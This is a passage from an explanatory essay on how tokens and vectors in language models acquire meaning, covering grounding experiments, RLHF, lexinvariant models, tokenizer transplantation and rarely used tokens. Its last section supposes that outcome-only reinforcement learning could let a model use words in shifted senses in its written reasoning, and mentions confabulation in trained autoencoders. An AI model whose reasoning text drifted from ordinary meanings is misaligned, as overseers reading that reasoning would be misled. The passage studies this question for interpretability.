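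Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who drew small grid worlds in text characters and gave language models examples that matched some positions with words such as "left" or "northeast". GPT-3, the largest model, generalised to grids and direction words that the examples had not covered, and to rotated worlds, but smaller models did not. Rotating a world keeps the relations between directions but changes where each word points, so GPT-3 must have taken the orientation from the examples.

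Patel and Pavlick ran a similar test with colours, in which the examples matched words such as "red" with numerical codes such as (255, 0, 0). GPT-3 also performed well on colour words that weren't in the examples. These results suggest that the model had learned from text how colours relate to one another and how directions relate to one another, and that a few examples connected the words to a particular screen or grid.

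Later work extended the comparison beyond these special domains. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that in 2023, Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard found accurate linear maps between the vectors of 12 language models trained only on text and those of 14 models trained only on images. Larger models matched better. These results make it less likely that the structure is peculiar to one vocabulary, but even a good match shows only that the relations among the vectors are similar.

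Real vocabularies are also much less symmetrical than a compass. "North" appears near "cold" and "Arctic", at least in English, which helps distinguish it from "south". Piantadosi and Hill cite earlier work that aligned word vectors from different languages well enough to translate between them, without a prior list of matching words. With enough relations, there may be only one good way to match two vocabularies, although someone still has to understand one of them to know what the words in the other mean.

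### Human feedback as a link to facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models can use words to refer to things in the world, not just relate words to each other. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can refer to it because they learned the word from others, and a model can learn the word from others too. They also require the system to have learned a function whose success depends on how the world is. Predicting the next token doesn't meet this requirement by itself, because the prediction is judged against another piece of text.

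Reinforcement learning from human feedback can supply such a function. People rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and training makes answers like the higher-ranked ones more likely. An answer then fails if it misdescribes the world, even if it resembles ordinary text. Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the argument, more tentatively, to models that receive examples of a task in the prompt, as GPT-3 did with the colours.

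On this account, the token "uranium" could refer to uranium in a chat model but not in the model it was made from, even if its unembedding were the same in both. Before claiming that a direction represents uranium rather than the use of a word, a researcher would have to look at how each model learned its task as well as at the vectors.

Critics dispute what the link achieves. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding, a question that Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people supply any connection to the world, so models avoid the problem without solving it. Researchers have long disagreed about whether language models can understand language at all. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing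 researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could do so in a non-trivial sense.

Researchers can label directions without settling this dispute, because the label is their own word. Someone who labels a direction "female" is using an English word with the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. The label is right only if the model uses tokens such as "queen" and "woman" much as English speakers do. Experiments can vary both this usage and the vocabulary.

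### Predicting text without fixed token vectors

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, trained models in which tokens have no lasting vectors. They gave every token a new random vector for each training sequence, kept it fixed within that sequence, and used it for both input and output. To such a model, "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" are the same text, because each is a consistent respelling of the other.

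The model has to infer each symbol's role from the text. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a language that has only two sentences, "babbbb" and "ababab". The text "aba" could begin either the second sentence or the first with its letters exchanged, so "a" and "b" are equally likely to come next. After "abab", only the second sentence fits, so the next letter must be "a".

Their main models had 150 million parameters and read sequences of 512 tokens. The researchers compared them with standard models by perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. With a vocabulary of about 130 characters, the gap between the two kinds of model started at around nine times the standard model's average perplexity. After 511 characters, perplexity was 3.38 for the model without fixed vectors and 2.00 for the standard model.

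With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly, since most tokens hardly recur within 512 positions. Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any language, an ideal model of this kind approaches the true probabilities once the text is long enough. The length their proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the vocabulary, so going from 128 characters to 32,000 tokens would multiply it by about 250.

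To see whether the model had identified the letters, the researchers gave it English text in a substitution cipher and trained a small network to read the true letter from the model's final-layer vector. By the end of the sequences, the recovered cipher keys were 99.6% correct on average. The small network was the same for all sequences, so the final layer must contain the letter's identity in a fairly stable form, even though the letter's output vector changes from sequence to sequence.

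This is an unusually clear case of a stable internal property with no fixed relation to an output token. A direction that raises the score of "t" in one sequence raises the scores of an arbitrary mixture of symbols in the next, so the property could not be named from a token readout. Huang and colleagues could name it because they trained the small network on the true letters. The result doesn't contradict the identifiability theorem, which assumes one unembedding per token. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information in the form the small network reads.

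Ordinary language models have fixed token vectors, and Huang and colleagues consider their own model, which lacks them, too extreme for most practical uses. Their experiment shows that a model can recover much of a token's role from its use in a single text. When the vocabulary is small, a fixed link between tokens and vectors is helpful but largely unnecessary.

### Giving a trained model another vocabulary

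If latent concepts depended closely on particular tokens, replacing a trained model's vocabulary should destroy them. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that their equivalence result extends to the tokens two vocabularies share. This would limit the loss in theory, but tokenization makes the conjecture harder to prove than it sounds.

Suppose two models give the same probabilities for the next word of a text, with 30% for "princess", 10% for "principal" and 20% for "queen". One model's vocabulary has "princess" as a token, and the other's splits it into "prin" and "cess". Both split "principal" into "prin" and "cipal". The token "prin" then has a probability of 10% in the first model and 40% in the second. Its log-odds against "queen" are −0.69 in the first and 0.69 in the second, although both models predict the same text and both vocabularies contain "prin" and "queen".

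A shared token can therefore have a different use in each model, depending on which other tokens are available. Any theorem about shared tokens would have to exclude such cases or correct for them.

Engineers do replace vocabularies. Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, describe a way to do this without further training. The method uses a second, "donor" model that already has the new vocabulary. It approximates the donor's vector for each new token as a weighted sum of the vectors for a few tokens that both models have, then applies the same weights to the first model's vectors for those tokens. For example, if "princess" in the donor is half "queen" plus half "girl", and the first model has (0, 2) for "queen" and (−1, 1) for "girl", then "princess" becomes (−0.5, 1.5) in the first model.

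The weights of an exact linear combination would stay valid under any linear transformation between the two models. But the method uses only a few tokens and selects them by similarity, which depends on angles that the output probabilities don't determine. The method works to the extent that separately trained models happen to arrange their shared tokens alike, up to a rotation. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that they approximately do.

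That project used the method to replace the 151,000-token vocabulary of three Qwen3 models, of up to 4 billion parameters, with a Portuguese vocabulary of 49,000 tokens. This removed about 68% of the parameters in the token embeddings. Before any further training, the models kept much of their performance on the harder set of benchmarks. They did worse on an easier set that depends more on predicting text fluently.

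The layers between the two matrices can evidently keep working with a very different list of tokens. This suggests that many latent concepts don't depend on the particular vocabulary, though their readouts do. The top tokens for a "female" direction might now be "rainha" and "mulher" instead of "queen" and "woman", and a reader would need to know Portuguese to give it the same name. This is a mild test, however, because the method builds each new token from old ones and so preserves most of the relations the model had learned.

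*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) summarises earlier findings that models need extensive further training after their tokenizer is replaced to avoid losing performance, and that larger additions to a vocabulary take longer to learn. One common starting point for a new token is the average of the vectors for its old pieces. For example, the vector for "princess" would start halfway between the vectors for "prin" and "cess". Until training adjusts the new vector, the token's string in the lookup table is a poor guide to what the vector does.

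### Tokens that hardly occur in the training text

Some tokens remain in that condition. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, and it can include strings that almost never appear in the text the model then learns from. The arithmetic of training shows what happens to them. After each prediction, the basic update to the unembedding of token y is

change in g(y) = η (1 − p(y | x)) f(x) if y was the next token
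change in g(y) = −η p(y | x) f(x) if it was not

where η is a small positive number. The upper line moves g(y) towards the contexts in which the token occurs, which is how its vector comes to reflect its use. A token that never occurs receives only the lower kind of update, which pushes it away from every context the model reads.

Two unused tokens therefore receive nearly the same updates in training and tend to end up with similar unembeddings, even if one is a username and the other a fragment of computer code. A direction that points away from typical contexts would raise the logits of both, along with those of the other unused tokens. This may explain the odd strings at the top of some readouts in Gemma 2, which belonged to features that mostly did not promote any word.

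The first premise fails for these tokens because the model has had no chance to learn their use, even if a reader knows what the strings mean. Rare tokens are an intermediate case, since their vectors reflect the few contexts in which they appeared. It is therefore worth checking how often a token occurs in the training text before using it in a label.

### Whether usage can change while the tokens stay the same

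Training on human text rewards a model for using tokens as people do. Reinforcement learning keeps the same list of tokens but rewards the model for something else, so whether its usage stays close to English depends on what determines the reward.

The human feedback that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe should discourage a change of meaning, because people would give low rankings to answers that used "ant" for spiders. If the reward instead came from an automatic check of only the final answer to a problem, the model could swap "ant" and "spider" in its working without losing any reward, provided it also read them in the swapped sense. The reward wouldn't favour the swap either, so a model that started with ordinary English might well keep using it.

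Natural-language autoencoders are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards reconstruction and has a weak link to human readers. Lek and colleagues measured an increase in writing defects and confabulations while the list of tokens stayed the same. But these are faults of whole descriptions, so they don't show that any particular word acquired a new meaning.

A more direct test would be to give the trained model's text to an earlier version with the same vocabulary. If the earlier version could use the text as well as the trained model could, the words would probably have kept their roles. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the trained model might have become better at using the same information. Words can also have unusual effects without reinforcement learning. For example, the machine-only synonym "lack" shortened Gemma's answers.

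A token's meaning could also change in only one kind of text. A model might use "ant" normally in its answers but differently in its written reasoning, with the same unembedding for both. The readout would then be ambiguous, as it is for "bat", and a researcher would have to examine each kind of text separately to learn which use a direction supports.
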